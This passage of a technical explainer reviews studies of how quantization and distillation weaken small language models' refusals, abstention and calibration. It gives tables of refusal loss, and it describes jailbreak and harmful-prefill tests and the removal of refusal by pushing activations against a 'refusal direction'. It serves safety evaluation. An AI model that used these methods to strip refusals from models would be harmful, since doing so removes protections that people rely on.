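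GPTQ rounds the weights in turn and adjusts the remaining ones to offset the error so far. Suppose the weights 0.34 and 0.22 multiply nearly equal inputs, so the output depends mostly on their sum, 0.56. Round-to-nearest gives 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.3, adds the missing 0.04 to the second, and rounds the resulting 0.26 to 0.3. The sum is then 0.6, which is closer to 0.56.

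llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal devices, has its own formats, which it stores in GGUF files. In the name Q4_K_M, the 4 is the number of bits for most weights, the K refers to a scheme that nests small groups inside larger blocks, and the M stands for a medium-sized mix that keeps some layers at higher precision. The average comes to about 5 bits per weight. "4-bit" can therefore describe several builds of one model, each with different rounding errors.

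### Builds that answer well but refuse less

A developer who checks only that a quantized build still answers well is assuming that it also still refuses when it should. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested this assumption on 51 model-format pairs. The six models had between 1 and 7 billion weights. Eleven of the builds used AWQ or GPTQ at 4 bits, and the rest were 16-bit originals or llama.cpp formats from 8 bits down to 2.

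Each build answered 735 prompts that tested quality, such as requests for summaries and code, and 468 that tested safety. Kadadekar looked for builds whose quality fell by no more than 2 points while their refusal rate on harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. Nine builds met both conditions. The quality measure in the table is BERTScore, which compares the meaning of an answer with that of a reference answer.

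| Model | Format | Change in quality, points | Change in refusal rate, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

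A developer who tested safety only if quality had dropped could have shipped all nine builds. Seven of the nine are among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. Two more of those 11, both made from Qwen2.5-1.5B, lost quality as well as refusals, so a quality check would have caught them.

The size of these losses depends on how refusals are counted. The table's figures appear to come from matching stock refusal phrases, because Kadadekar separately reports labels from an AI judge, Gemma 3 12B, that read the replies. The two methods gave refusal rates 65 points apart for Mistral-7B's Q4_K_M build. By the judge's labels, no Q3_K_S build changed by more than 8.2 points, so the Llama build in that format would not have met the 10-point condition. But the judge found changes of up to 57 points among AWQ builds and 51 among GPTQ builds. A second AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, gave the same label as the first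 on 90 percent of 11,470 replies, but no person labeled any of them.

The llama.cpp formats with 4 or more bits did much better. By the first judge's labels, the refusal rate changed by no more than 2.7 points in any of those builds. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M builds after further checks and does not recommend approving any format without a direct safety test.

Kadadekar also correlated quality with safety within each of the six models, using 36 pairs of measures. Every pair correlated positively in some models and negatively in others. Chance could produce many of these splits, because each correlation rests on only a few builds. If quality and safety were unrelated, all six correlations for a pair would have the same sign only about once in 32 times. The nine builds are stronger evidence that good answers don't guarantee refusals.

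### Two models that shifted in opposite directions

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B with their own 8-bit and 4-bit copies. The main 4-bit copies used round-to-nearest quantization with groups of 64 weights.

In two tests, an AI judge decided whether each reply did what the request asked. The continuation test gave the model 562 requests, each with the start of a harmful reply, and Kaya measured how often the model continued it. The jailbreak test used 400 requests designed to get around a model's refusals, and the model wrote the whole reply.

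The 8-bit copies served as a control. They predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as the originals, so any change in their verdicts shows how unstable single verdicts are. The table gives the results of the continuation test.

| Model | Verdicts that changed, 8-bit | Change in harmful rate, 8-bit | Verdicts that changed, 4-bit | Change in harmful rate, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | +0.7 points | 18.0% | +6.2 points |
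| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.1% | −1.2 points | 18.5% | 0.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.0% | −1.2 points | 8.0% | −1.6 points |

Verdicts changed because each model always wrote its most probable next token. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding error can change which one the model writes, and the rest of the reply then differs. Most of these changes canceled out. The 4-bit Llama copy got a different verdict from the original on 104 requests, 52 in each direction. A developer therefore can't conclude that quantization weakened refusal from one request that the original refused and the copy answered.

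Only Qwen2.5-3B shifted on the continuation test, where its harmful replies rose from 18.0 to 24.2 percent. Kaya also labeled 800 replies by hand without knowing which build had produced them. By these labels, the increase was 19.4 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 6.0 to 33.4. The judge probably missed harm in replies that were cut off at the 128-token limit just as the model began to comply. Both sets of labels support an increase, but its size is uncertain.

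On the jailbreak test, the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied less often than the original, 34.8 percent of the time compared with 45.0 percent. But it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, 15.2 percent compared with 9.5 percent, so it wasn't better at recognizing harm. Its refusal rate on plainly worded harmless requests barely changed. Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift on either main test.

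### Errors of the same size with different effects

Any change to the weights as large as 4-bit rounding might weaken refusal. To test this, Kaya built copies with other errors of the same size. If W is the original weights and E is the rounding error, the real 4-bit copy is W + E. Kaya also tried multiples of the error:

altered weights = W + a × E

For the weight of 0.34, E is −0.04, so the weight is 0.30 in the real copy (a = 1), 0.32 in the half-error copy (a = ½), 0.26 in the double-error copy (a = 2), and 0.38 in the mirror copy (a = −1). Kaya made six more copies with random errors, three by shuffling the real errors among the weights in each group and three by using random numbers of the same overall size.

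The table shows the two cases in which the 4-bit copy shifted. Each number is the change from the 16-bit original in the same software, and a positive number means more compliance.

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, continuation test | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak test |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit error | +6.2 points | −10.3 points |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
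| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Random errors, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | Build failed | −5.2 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

Reversing the error reversed the estimated shift, and a larger error produced a larger shift. Random errors produced an average shift close to zero, although the shifts in individual copies of Llama ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points. The direction of each shift seems to depend on the pattern of rounding errors. Q4_K_M did not shift either model significantly. Bit count doesn't explain its result for Qwen2.5-3B, because round-to-nearest with groups of 32 also averages 5 bits per weight, yet it raised harmful replies by 4.1 points.

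Six random copies allow only a rough estimate. The three shuffled copies of Llama averaged −4.8 points, almost half the real shift, so shuffling may not have removed the whole effect. Neither mirror result differs significantly from zero on its own. Kaya also didn't test quantization-aware training, which Apple and Google use for their phone models.

### Why the studies seem to disagree about Llama-3.2-3B

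Kadadekar found that AWQ and GPTQ made Llama-3.2-3B refuse far less often, while Kaya found no clear change under AWQ and lower compliance under GPTQ. The studies differ in several ways, any of which could explain the conflicting results.

| Llama-3.2-3B | Kadadekar | Kaya |
|---|---|---|
| AWQ result | Refuses 22.7 points less often | Complies 1.0 point more often, which could be chance |
| GPTQ result | Refuses 20.9 points less often | Complies 5.2 points less often |
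| Quantization software | AutoAWQ and AutoGPTQ | mlx-lm |
| Requests | Include plain harmful requests | Jailbreak attempts |
| What the main score counts | Replies that refuse | Replies that do what was asked |

Both results could be right, even for the same build. A vague or garbled reply neither refuses nor helps, so it would count as a lost refusal for Kadadekar and as non-compliance for Kaya. Phrase matching can also miss refusals with unfamiliar wording. Kadadekar found that when builds lost refusals, their remaining refusals tended to be longer and to begin in more varied ways, which makes such misses more likely.

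The two studies also used different files. AWQ and GPTQ depend on the sample text and the details of the program, so two AWQ builds of one model can have different rounding errors. Kaya's round-to-nearest copy of Llama did not comply more often with plain harmful requests, but Kaya did not test the AWQ and GPTQ copies on those requests. Settling the disagreement would require running both studies' files on the same requests and scoring the responses with the same judge.

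Neither study found a large change in refusal with Q4_K_M. It is a reasonable format to try first, but Kadadekar rejected one of the six Q4_K_M builds, so it still needs testing.

### Other audits of refusal

No quantization method has been safest for every model. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) gave 1,067 difficult safety questions to two models and their quantized builds. The table shows the share of replies that an AI judge rated safe.

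| Format | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIP#, 4 bits | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.0% | 77.9% |

QUIK, which leaves some important weights unrounded, was the safest 4-bit method for Llama but the least safe for Mistral. For Llama, AQLM at 2 bits was safer than QUIP# at 4 bits, so ranking the two by bit count would have been wrong. Five language experts rated replies from some of the Llama builds and found QUIK almost as safe as the original. With QUIP# at 2 bits, unsafe replies rose from 7.4 to 13.5 percent, and 6.3 percent of replies were gibberish or repeated text.

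*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) reports a broader test of nine models, in which 4-bit AWQ quantization kept the success rate of harmful requests level or lowered it in seven. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the weakest of the nine before quantization, whose rate rose from 18.5 to 36.0 percent. An average over all nine models would have made quantization look harmless to a developer about to ship SmolLM3-3B.

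Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama, whose 2026 study of 16 models Kaya cites, found that quantization shrinks decision margins, the gaps between the scores of the two best options. A small shift in scores won't change the outcome if refusing scores 3 points higher than complying, but it might if the gap is only 0.1. A model whose refusals mostly have small margins could therefore lose many of them at once.

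### Why perplexity, quality and internal signals miss the change

Developers often check a quantized build with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. For N tokens to which the model gave probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

Perplexity is based on an average over all the tokens in a test, and lower is better. Changes in refusal behavior have little effect on it, because refusal depends mostly on the first few words of replies to rare requests. Suppose a test has 10,000 tokens and 10 of them determine whether the model refuses. If the log-probability of each of those 10 falls by 2, perplexity rises by only 0.2 percent, although the model is about seven times less likely to choose each of those tokens.

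The perplexity of Kaya's half-error copy of Llama rose by about 0.5 percent, too little for most checks to flag, but its compliance on the jailbreak test fell by 5.8 points. Conversely, quantizing Qwen2.5-3B to MXFP4, a 4-bit format with unevenly spaced levels, raised its perplexity by about 30 percent without a significant shift on the continuation test.

A change in the runtime software can have the same effect even when the weights don't change. To save memory, some programs also quantize the key–value (KV) cache, where a model keeps its working data on the conversation so far. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou found in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* that quantizing the cache made Mistral-7B lose 15.2 percent of its refusals, while its perplexity rose by only 3 percent. A developer who turns this setting on has made a new build and needs to test it again.

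Ordinary test scores don't predict the direction of a change either. Rahimov (2026), in *Capability-Specific Degradation of Quantized Small Language Models*, measured seven small models before and after 4-bit quantization. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, whose refusal behavior shifted in opposite directions in Kaya's study, each lost about 3 percent of their score on science questions and 19 percent on math in several languages. Rahimov used a different 4-bit format from Kaya, so the comparison is rough, but these scores give no indication of opposite changes in refusal.

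Researchers have also looked inside the model for signs that it may stop refusing harmful requests. They average its internal activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones, and call the difference between the averages the refusal direction. Pushing the activity against this direction makes many models stop refusing. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that a build will keep refusing if the direction survives quantization.

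Kadadekar found that the direction survived in every AWQ and GPTQ build examined, with a similarity to the original above 0.97 (1 means identical), even though many of these builds had lost a large share of their refusals. The direction alone doesn't show how far the model's activity lies along it. Kaya measured that distance, but several builds moved nearly as far as the 4-bit Qwen copy without complying more. An average shift also doesn't show how many requests were close to the point where refusal turns into compliance.

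In another study, an internal measure got worse but the model's behavior did not. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) scored how well a model's internal activity separates dangerous requests from harmless ones that sound alarming. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. When Qwen3-1.7B was quantized to 4 bits, its score fell from 0.895 to 0.854, but its share of harmful replies also fell slightly, from 20.4 to 18.8 percent. The lower score may reflect a weakness that other requests would expose, so developers can use it to decide where to test more, but it can't replace counting the model's harmful replies.

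### Calibration and abstention

There is much less evidence on how quantization changes abstention than on how it changes refusal. The closest evidence comes from two recent text studies that used questions about social bias.

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, tested three models with about 4 to 7 billion weights on 12,148 short passages. Each passage mentioned two people and came with a question it didn't answer, such as which of them was bad with computers, so the right choice was always "unknown". The models' average rate of choosing it fell steadily with the number of bits, from 76.4 percent at 16 bits to 63.1 percent at 3 bits.

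The table shows how many questions got a stereotyped answer at least once in five tries from the quantized build but never from the original.

| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Rise in perplexity at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% |

These questions started with no stereotyped answers, so the number of such answers could only rise. Erol's blur test of a 4-bit vision model has the same selection problem. Some questions that had always drawn stereotyped answers drew fewer after quantization. But the overall share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5 percent at 16 bits to 24.2 percent at 3 bits, so selection can't explain the whole change, and these models did guess more often at 3 bits.

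Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, found no such general trend in 50 builds at 4 or 8 bits, made from ten models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. Answers the model had been uncertain about were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than confident ones, and 4-bit builds changed four to six times as many answers as 8-bit builds. On one set of questions, 21 percent of answers switched between biased and unbiased while the overall score did not change significantly.

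Part of the disagreement may come from how the two studies determined a model's answer. Rath and Maliakkal had the model write the letter of its answer. Hua and colleagues compared the probabilities of the full answers. By that method, the models gave "unknown" almost no probability on the same type of question even before quantization, so quantization could not reduce abstention much. A developer should measure abstention the same way the app will detect it.

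Hua and colleagues also found that the overall spread of the models' uncertainty hardly changed. This doesn't show that calibration survived, because calibration also depends on how many answers are right. If the original gives 100 readings a confidence of 80 percent and gets 80 right, a quantized build that gives them the same confidence but gets 74 right is overconfident by 6 percentage points. Kadadekar examined confidence only to see whether it could identify the builds that had lost refusals, and it couldn't.

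There is even less evidence for models that take images. Erol's comparison of 4-bit and 16-bit builds covered 100 images and measured accuracy after blur, but not how often either build abstained. None of the studies in this section tested whether quantization makes a model more likely to invent a dose from a blurred label. The results on text make this plausible, particularly below 4 bits, but a developer would have to measure the effect to confirm it.

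Even a small change in confidence can move an answer across the gate's threshold, so the developer should fit the temperature and the threshold on scores from the build that will ship.

### Preventing and repairing the damage

The simplest remedy is to quantize to 8 bits. None of Kaya's 8-bit builds shifted significantly after correction for the number of tests. But a 3-billion-weight model takes 3.2 GB at 8.5 bits per weight, compared with 1.7 GB at 4.5 bits, and many phone apps can't rely on having 3.2 GB of memory.

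Adding a few bits may not be enough to restore the original model's behavior. On the continuation test, the rate of harmful replies was 6.2 points higher for the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B than for the original. Using smaller quantization groups reduced the gap to 4.1 points, but a format that kept some layers at 6 bits widened it to 8.0.

A developer could instead retrain the 16-bit model to refuse more reliably and then quantize it again, but rounding can erase small corrections. If retraining moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.34, the quantized weight is still 0.3. Prosvirnin and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-4B that someone had edited to stop it refusing. At 4 bits, its internal score for recognizing danger rose from 0.59 to 0.68, and its harmful replies fell from 90.4 to 87.5 percent. The researchers suggest that rounding partly undid the edit, but the fall in harmful replies amounts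 to nine of 313 requests and could be chance.

Newer methods address safety during quantization. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, add a safety objective to post-training quantization (PTQ), which quantizes a finished model. A contrastive loss rewards a model for staying close to one example and away from another, for instance close to the original's safe replies and away from unsafe ones. Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, use the quantization step to restore a model's safety training.

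Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Q-resafe* that every quantization method they tested weakened safety. They propose repairing the quantized build with a patch that takes the rounding into account. They also varied the sampling settings and found that a modest change in temperature was enough to turn a refusal into a harmful reply, so a repair that works at one setting may fail at another.

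Neither Kadadekar nor Kaya tested these three methods, so we have no independent results for them on the small models in those studies. A developer who uses one should test the repaired model as a new build and include harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests alone.

### A paired comparison with an 8-bit control

The comparison below runs the same inputs through the original, an 8-bit copy and the build that will ship. It follows Kaya's design and adds tests of abstention.

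1. Make both copies from the same 16-bit weights. Use the same prompt format, reply limit and, for the first run, the most probable token at every step. Run the original twice to see whether its replies repeat exactly. If the phone uses different software, run the original in that software as well, so that a software difference doesn't look like an effect of quantization.
2. Choose inputs that cover each behavior: harmful requests, harmless requests that sound alarming, legible photos or recordings, and ones that don't contain the answer. Include the kinds of degraded input that users will produce.
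3. Decide in advance how large a change is acceptable for each behavior.
4. Label each full reply without knowing which build wrote it. If an AI judge does the labeling, have a person check the inputs on which its verdicts differ between builds, and a random sample of the rest.
5. For each behavior, count the inputs on which only the original behaved correctly (lost) and those on which only the copy did (gained).

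The change in the rate is

shift = (gained − lost) / n

where n is the number of inputs. An approximate 95 percent confidence interval is the shift plus or minus

1.96 × √(lost + gained − (gained − lost)²/n) / n

Running both builds on the same inputs gives a more precise comparison than using two separate samples, because inputs on which both did the same thing cancel out. In Kaya's jailbreak test of 400 requests, the original Llama complied with 54 that the 4-bit copy did not, and the copy complied with 13 that the original did not. The difference of 41 requests is a 10.3-point drop in the compliance rate.

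The next table applies the method to an app that reads medicine labels, with invented numbers and 400 inputs per row.

| Correct behavior | 8-bit copy: lost, gained | 4-bit copy: lost, gained | Shift of the 4-bit copy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains when the dose is illegible | 16, 14 | 52, 16 | −9.0 points (−12.9 to −5.1) |
| Reads a legible dose correctly | 9, 10 | 15, 12 | −0.8 points (−3.3 to +1.8) |
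| Helps with a harmless request that sounds alarming | 7, 6 | 20, 8 | −3.0 points (−5.6 to −0.4) |

Suppose the developer had decided to accept a loss of up to 5 points. The 4-bit copy reads legible labels about as well as the original, so it would have passed a test of accuracy alone. But it abstains much less often on illegible labels, and the whole interval for that loss is beyond the limit. The woman with the tablets would hear more invented doses from this build. The result for harmless requests is unclear because the interval extends slightly past 5 points, so the developer needs to test more inputs.

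The 8-bit copy behaved differently from the original on 30 illegible labels, but the differences nearly canceled out in the overall rate. If that rate had clearly shifted, the developer should have checked for a mistake in the prompt format, the software or the labeling before blaming 4-bit rounding.

After this first run, the developer should repeat the test with the sampling settings the app will use and several replies per input. Prasad and Pal found that a measure of how often decisions changed reached 53 percent for some models at a high temperature, even when average safety changed little. The developer should also check that replies end properly. In 10.5 percent of replies to harmless prompts, Kaya's MXFP4 copy of Qwen2.5-3B added an invented next message from the user. An app might display that message or act on it.

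The comparison needs repeating after any change to the number format, group size, conversion program, runtime or cache settings. Developers who use the model built into a phone usually can't obtain its 16-bit original, but they can save the current version's replies and compare them with the replies to the same inputs after each system update.

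## What distillation and small size change

A developer can compare a quantized build with the same model at 16 bits, but a distilled student is a different network from its teacher and learns only the behavior in its training data. If that data includes few examples of the teacher declining to answer, the student can match the teacher's answers and still decline far less often.

### The distillation loss

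During training, the teacher and the student each give every possible next token a raw score, or logit. As in temperature scaling, the developer divides both sets of scores by the same temperature, T, before converting them into probabilities. Let p stand for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, use a common form of the loss with two terms:

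loss = (1 − α) × (−log q of the correct token) + α × Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The first term is the ordinary training loss, which always uses a temperature of 1. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The weight α sets how much the teacher influences the student's training.

Suppose the teacher is given a blurred label and scores three replies 4, 2 and 0. For simplicity, each reply is a single token.

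| Reply | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 | Student, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "5 mg" | 87% | 67% | 98% |
| "0.5 mg" | 12% | 24% | 1% |
| "I can't read it" | 2% | 9% | 1% |

If the training text contains "5 mg", the student's ordinary loss is only 0.02, so training on that loss alone would barely change the student. Its KL divergence from the teacher at T = 1 is 0.19, because its output doesn't reflect the teacher's uncertainty about the decimal point. Raising T gives the less likely replies more weight in training.

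### Probabilities, written answers and feedback

Learning from probabilities requires access to the teacher's scores and usually a shared tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (Rath, 2026) tried this method on nine pairs of models with different tokenizers, and none of the students produced usable answers.

A student can also learn from the teacher's written answers, as if they were ordinary training text. This works with a closed server model, but it loses much of the information about the teacher's uncertainty. If the teacher always writes its most likely reply to the blurred label, the student's training text contains only "5 mg" and leaves out the 12 percent chance the teacher gave "0.5 mg".

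In on-policy distillation, the student writes the reply and the teacher supplies its own probabilities at each token. The loss usually reverses the two models' roles in the KL divergence:

loss = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

This penalizes the student for favoring tokens to which the teacher gives low probability. The student gets feedback on its own mistakes, which may never occur in text the teacher generated.

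### How a student stops abstaining

Rath trained small student models on a teacher model's answers to 51,760 everyday instructions, almost none of which were abstentions. Rath then tested the students on the 12,148 unanswerable questions about social bias that Rath and Maliakkal had used for quantized models. As a control, Rath trained another version of each student on the same instructions with the dataset's original answers. Because random sampling alone changes some answers, Rath also measured how often each untrained student switched from abstaining to a stereotyped answer between runs.

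| Student | Abstained before training | Abstentions lost between runs | Extra loss, control | Extra loss, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 77% | 0.3% | 3.0 to 6.4 points | 5.8 to 8.0 points |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 83% | 0.4% | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 5% | 14.5% | −6.6 to −2.9 | −2.5 to 1.4 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 19% | 27% | 10.0 to 11.0 | 9.7 to 15.7 |

The first two students had abstained reliably before training. Both kinds of training made them abstain less, and distillation lowered their abstention rates by a few points more than the other kind. Much of the damage therefore comes from training on data without abstentions, regardless of who wrote the answers. The other two students' abstentions were too unstable to support firm conclusions.

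The distilled student models mostly did not copy their new stereotyped answers from the teacher. In ten students that Rath examined, the teacher had abstained on 50 to 95 percent of the questions where the student gave a new stereotyped answer.

Learning from probabilities instead of written answers did not reliably prevent the loss. With a teacher from the same family, it cut Gemma-2-2B's extra loss from 5.8 points to 0.4. For OLMo-2-1B, it raised the extra loss from 9.9 points to 19.7.

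A test in which every question has an answer can't reveal any of this. Suppose a teacher and its student each read 90 of 100 legible labels correctly, so they tie on a test that uses only those labels. On 100 illegible labels, the teacher abstains 80 times and the student 30 times, and each invents a dose for the rest. With the earlier penalties of 20 for a wrong dose and 4 for an abstention, the teacher's total penalty on the illegible labels is 720 and the student's is 1,520.

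### Teaching a student to abstain

The obvious fix is to add examples of abstention to the training data. Rath trained SmolLM2-1.7B on such examples, then tested it on four-option science questions, all of which had an answer. In a second run, each question also included the option "Cannot be determined".

| Abstentions added to the training data | Accuracy, four options | Accuracy with the extra option | Chose the extra option |
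|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | 76% | 73% | 14% |
| None | 76% | 76% | 3% |
| 1% | 77% | 34% | 63% |
| 2% | 68% | 13% | 85% |
| 7% | 75% | 4% | 95% |

The student had learned to choose the abstention option whenever it saw one. This matters for phone apps that make the model pick from a fixed list, such as "with food", "without food" and "can't read". Pairing each unanswerable question with an answerable version didn't fix this. Varying the format of the examples fixed it, but the student then lost its original abstentions.

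*Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) reports a better result on SQuAD 2.0, a test that asks answerable and unanswerable questions about short passages. The method uses a strong and a weak teacher. Its Qwen3 student abstained correctly 71.6 percent of the time and its Llama student 73.0 percent. Both beat the strong teacher on abstention and on overall answer accuracy, so they had not simply learned to abstain more. The method differs from Rath's repair in both its training signal and its answer format, so it isn't clear which explains the better result.

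### Harmless data and the chat template

Distillation on harmless tasks can also weaken refusal. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained three student models on databricks-dolly-15k, a set of ordinary instructions, and weighted the distillation and ordinary losses equally.

The experiment varied the chat template, the set of special markers that tells a model where the user's turn ends and its own begins. Some student models were trained with these markers and others on plain text. Every student then received harmful requests in the normal chat format. The table shows the share of requests that succeeded, according to AI judges.

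| Student and test | Before training | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, chat template | Ordinary training, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 41.7% |
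| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 31.9% |

The chat template made distillation more damaging in all six rows. Ordinary training on the same data (last column) did about as much harm to Qwen and raised Gemma's SORRY-Bench figure even further, so the teacher was often not the cause. Llama's HarmBench result is the clearest case of distillation adding to the damage.

Budathoki and colleagues' figures suggest that the combination of templates is the main cause, although they conclude that it is the student's template. Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate reached 51.4 percent when both models used the chat template, but only 18.3 percent when the student alone used it. The 18.3 percent figure is hard to explain, because half of the student's loss still came from ordinary training in the chat format, which did great damage by itself.

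Training on plain text and deploying with the chat template looks safer, but it improves helpfulness less. Gemma's helpfulness score, which measures overlap with reference answers, rose from 22.4 to 23.6 after training on plain text and to 30.2 after training with the chat template. The protection also depends on the app using the chat template. When the harmful requests lacked the chat markers, the Gemma student trained on plain text complied with 41.0 percent of SORRY-Bench, up from 19.9 percent before distillation.

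Internal measurements only partly reflected the loss of refusals. Gemma's refusal direction had a similarity of 0.53 to the original after training with the chat template and 0.99 after plain-text training. Llama's was still 0.97 after plain-text training, although its HarmBench rate had more than doubled. Kadadekar's quantized builds also lost refusals while the direction stayed intact.

### Refusals that made students less safe

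Training a student model on safe replies can still make it less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three students on its replies. They tested the students on 3,150 other prompts, also in ten languages, with GPT-4o as the judge.

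| Student | Unsafe replies before | After training on all replies | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The increases for Gemma and Qwen appeared again when the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds, but Llama's could be due to chance. An AI model classed about a third of o1-mini's replies as "boundary" cases, such as a careful discussion of a sensitive part of history. The researchers suspect that the students learned to engage with sensitive requests as o1-mini did, but not to distinguish which ones were safe to answer. Removing these replies from the training data made two of the three students safer than they had been before training.

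Training on fewer examples might also have done less damage, but that wouldn't explain why Llama and Qwen improved on their starting points. The safety test contained only harmful prompts, so it can't show whether the improved students also refused harmless requests. All three students became worse at math, whichever set of replies they learned from.

### Copied mistakes and copied confidence

A student can also learn its teacher's mistakes. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained more than 4,000 networks in 22 experimental setups to measure this. In most setups, the student had the same design and starting weights as the teacher, so it could in principle have copied the teacher perfectly. One control group trained without a teacher, and another used a fake teacher that gave every answer the same probability.

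The fake teacher often produced the largest gains in accuracy, so some of the benefit of distillation comes from discouraging extreme confidence rather than from what the teacher learned. When students did become more like the real teacher, their agreement with it usually rose more on its wrong answers than on its right ones. This gap grew as the teacher's weight, α, increased. Raising the temperature made students copy the teacher less.

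Part of the imbalance may be arithmetic. Suppose two separately trained networks agree on 95 percent of the inputs the teacher gets right and 40 percent of those it gets wrong. Distillation can add at most 5 percentage points to the first figure but up to 60 to the second. The networks tested classified images and sounds or predicted Shakespeare's text, so the results may not carry over to chat models. A developer should still check whether the student repeats the teacher's misreadings, particularly if the phone sends hard cases to that teacher.

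A student model can learn its teacher's confidence without the evidence that justified it. In some on-policy distillation methods, the teacher is a copy of the student that also sees the correct answer or a worked example. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of Certainty* that such a teacher trains the student to sound certain. Qwen3-8B's average stated confidence on tool-use tasks rose from 97.1 to 99.6 percent, while its accuracy rose from 64.7 to 67.6 percent. The probability that a right answer had a strictly higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.396 to 0.085, so a gate that relies on stated confidence could barely separate right answers from wrong ones.

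The gap between average confidence and accuracy narrowed in all eight of the researchers' comparisons, because accuracy rose more than confidence did, although they describe this as worsening overconfidence. The clearer harm was in the tool-use test, where confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones.

The proposed remedy is to have the student answer each training question several times, then train it to output its own success rate. If five of eight attempts are right, the target is 62.5 percent. On the tool-use tasks, this raised the probability of ranking a right answer above a wrong one to 0.555 and accuracy to 70.6 percent.

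The same problem could arise when a developer trains a phone model on blurred photos of medicine labels, using answers from a teacher model that saw the sharp originals. The phone model would learn to state doses that its own photo doesn't show. If no one can read the blurred label, the training answer should be an abstention.

### The effect of size alone

Very small models can have trouble abstaining correctly even before distillation. On another set of science questions that all had answers, Rath found that the original SmolLM2 chose "Cannot be determined" 37 percent of the time with 135 million weights, 93 percent with 360 million, and 7 percent with 1.7 billion, so the rate doesn't fall steadily as size increases.

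Distillation can also make larger students worse. Gemma-3-12B's rate of unsafe replies rose by 6.8 points after it was trained on the multilingual refusals. *The Illusion of Certainty* reports that stated confidence stayed near 100 percent after ordinary on-policy distillation in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion weights.

Du, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, offer a way to tell a student that has become more cautious from one that has become worse at spotting danger. If R is the share of ordinary requests it answers and S the share of hazardous ones it declines, its ability to distinguish them is

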